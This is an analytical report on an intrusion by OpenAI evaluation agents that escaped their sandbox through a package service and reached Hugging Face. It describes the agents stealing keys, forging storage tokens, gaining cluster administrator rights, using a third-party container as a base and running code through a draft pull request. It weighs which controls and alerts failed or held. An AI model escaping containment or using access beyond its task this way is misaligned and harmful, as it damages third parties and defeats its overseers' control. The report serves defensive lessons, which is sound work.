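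Nobody exploited a flaw in Tailscale's software, but the company still writes that "we should have been able to prevent it". It argues that the key didn't need to exist, because test machines can prove their identity with short-lived tokens. Making the key single-use would have been an even easier change, and would have let in at most one machine, or none if a legitimate test had already used the key.

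Tailscale also says its proxy, which adds credentials to requests, would have kept the agents from reading the 136 keys. Tailscale sells that proxy, and such proxies prevent the theft of a key but not its misuse. Its more persuasive point is that such keys remain in use because systems that issue temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up, so people put it off.

The agents also obtained a key used to sign tokens for Hugging Face's storage. They used it to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file. A rate limit on outgoing traffic would hardly have helped, since even at 10 megabits per second the transfer would have taken only about ten minutes. Keeping the key in a signing service would have prevented its theft, but perhaps not every forged token.

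### An administrator shared across clusters

The same batch of secrets included the credential for an internal connector, a service that staff and programs use to reach Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. Several clusters accepted this same credential, which belonged to `system:masters`, a built-in group with unlimited rights. trackr.live relays Hugging Face's report that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

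OpenAI's account is somewhat milder. The agent listed about 54 destinations that the connector offered and obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, which it used only to read an inventory. Other workloads created pods in two connected clusters, one of them a privileged pod. The accounts may differ only in whether they count the rights the agents held or the rights they used, and the control should be judged by the rights they held.

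The easiest change would have been to give each cluster its own credential, so that the agents had to steal many credentials instead of one. This helps only if the credentials are stored separately. If 54 credentials had been in the same Secret as the other keys, stealing them would have taken the agents perhaps a minute instead of a second.

### Signals that paged nobody

According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's detection software, which uses a language model to sort security events, connected the signs of the intrusion, but the alert was not escalated. July 11 was a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also came on weekends.

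Paging a person for that class of alert requires changing one rule. Whether it would have interrupted the attack depends on when the software made the connection, which the published accounts leave unclear. OpenAI dates the first command on a Hugging Face worker to 16:07 UTC, and Intelliway dates the takeover of nodes to 19:53, so a responder paged at the first command would have had less than four hours. Intelliway puts the agents' first probing of the cluster at 10:10, which would have allowed nearly ten hours, but this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's times.

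Kaspersky also recommends raising an alert's priority when errors multiply, because legitimate work rarely produces hundreds of failed logins on four systems within ten minutes. Most of the agents' actions failed, so simply counting failures might have worked as well as the language model did, although someone would still have had to be available to be paged.

### Controls that held

| Control | What it stopped | What the agents did instead |
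|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outbound network rules | Direct connections from the sandbox to the internet | Went through the package service |
| Kubernetes permissions at Hugging Face | An agent with a node's identity from reading secrets and listing other parts of the cluster | Other agents used accounts with wider rights |
| Container isolation at Modal | Access to the cloud provider's own systems or other customers | Used one customer's container as a base |

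Each of these controls worked as intended, but each time the agents found another route. The clearest success was blocking the agents' attempts to read secrets. An agent using GPT-5.6 had a production node's credentials but could see only that node and its pod. If the permissions of the storage driver and the connector had been as narrow as the node's, the intrusion might have gone no further than the workers.

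A customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents out containers, ran a public application there that executed submitted code without requiring a login, much like an open Ray dashboard. The agents took over the application's container and worked from it for most of the campaign. Modal says its platform was never compromised, and OpenAI agrees.

On July 13, the agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge new code), which caused Hugging Face's automated build system to run their code. Nobody merged the proposal, and nothing from it reached production. OpenAI doesn't say who closed it, so it is unclear whether a check stopped the agents or they gave up. Hugging Face later checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

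### What each company changed

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened admission control and changed its paging rules. These measures address most of the failures above. But replacing a credential doesn't by itself reduce its permissions, so the lasting benefit depends on whether the new credentials have narrower permissions and are no longer stored in one object.

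OpenAI made larger changes, removing Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had run and moving all workloads there into small virtual machines. Untrusted workloads are not allowed direct or transitive internet access, except to a service that returns stored copies of web pages. Two layers of network rules enforce this, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. On July 19, agents had created public load balancers that may have exposed internal systems to the internet.

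The web page service is now the obvious place to attack. OpenAI allows some other workloads, case by case, to fetch live pages through it. In May, agents used an earlier version of such a service to set up relays on Hugging Face's site. The new design is safer only if the part that untrusted sandboxes can reach can't fetch anything new.

OpenAI also now uses programs to monitor the models' written reasoning during training and evaluation and alert staff to dangerous behaviour, with a target of 30 minutes. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. In June, responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tuned its searches for such behaviour after it knew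 what to look for.

### The cost in paused work

OpenAI blocked the evaluation everywhere on July 20. By July 23, it had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use, which suggests that its list of running models was incomplete.

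Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, this incident and early signs that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities, so the losses from the pause can't all be attributed to the intrusion. The technical report doesn't estimate the intrusion's losses in money or computing time. Still, OpenAI almost certainly lost more by stopping training for weeks than it would have spent on read-only package access and a firewall rule.

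### Ordinary failure or a new class of attacker

The agents needed few flaws inside Hugging Face, which is the best evidence that the failure was ordinary. After the first code ran on a worker, trackr.live argues, nearly every step used a valid credential or a permission someone had already granted. Delinea breaks the credential theft into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, and in the other two they created a token with what they had read. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, but the settings it describes don't depend on its interpretation. Schneier on Security compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab and spread across the early internet in 1988.

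OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Its evidence is strongest for the part of the incident on its own side, where agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product within a few weeks, and agents in unrelated tests built on each other's discoveries. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one pod to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI has an interest in describing the intrusion as new, since being the first victim of a new kind of attack is easier to excuse than leaving a known route open. It also concedes that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

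Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) bases its argument on the number of actions. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 147 hours to review them all, far longer than the intrusion lasted. This is true, but the argument is weaker than it seems because defenders don't have to review every action, and paging someone once on Saturday might have been enough.

Hugging Face used a language model to analyse the agents' log in hours, a task it would have expected to take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack commands in the log, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

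The disagreement affects how quickly defenders need to respond more than which preventive settings they need. Blocking pods from the metadata service stops fast and slow attackers alike, so preventive settings should be the same on either view. A review on Monday morning is soon enough if an intruder needs a week to spread through a cluster, but useless if it needs only an afternoon. Persistent agents also make it less safe to leave a single gap for later, because they keep trying until they find it. Ordinary failure seems the better explanation of what happened at Hugging Face. At OpenAI, the new kind of attacker explains how the agents broke the package service, but not why the service still had outbound access after July 6.

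OpenAI has since written in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw mainly a security issue, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing the impossible tasks might have removed much of the motive with almost no downside, but impossible tasks are difficult to tell from very hard ones in advance. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. Over many thousands of runs, some agents could still look for a way out through the package service.
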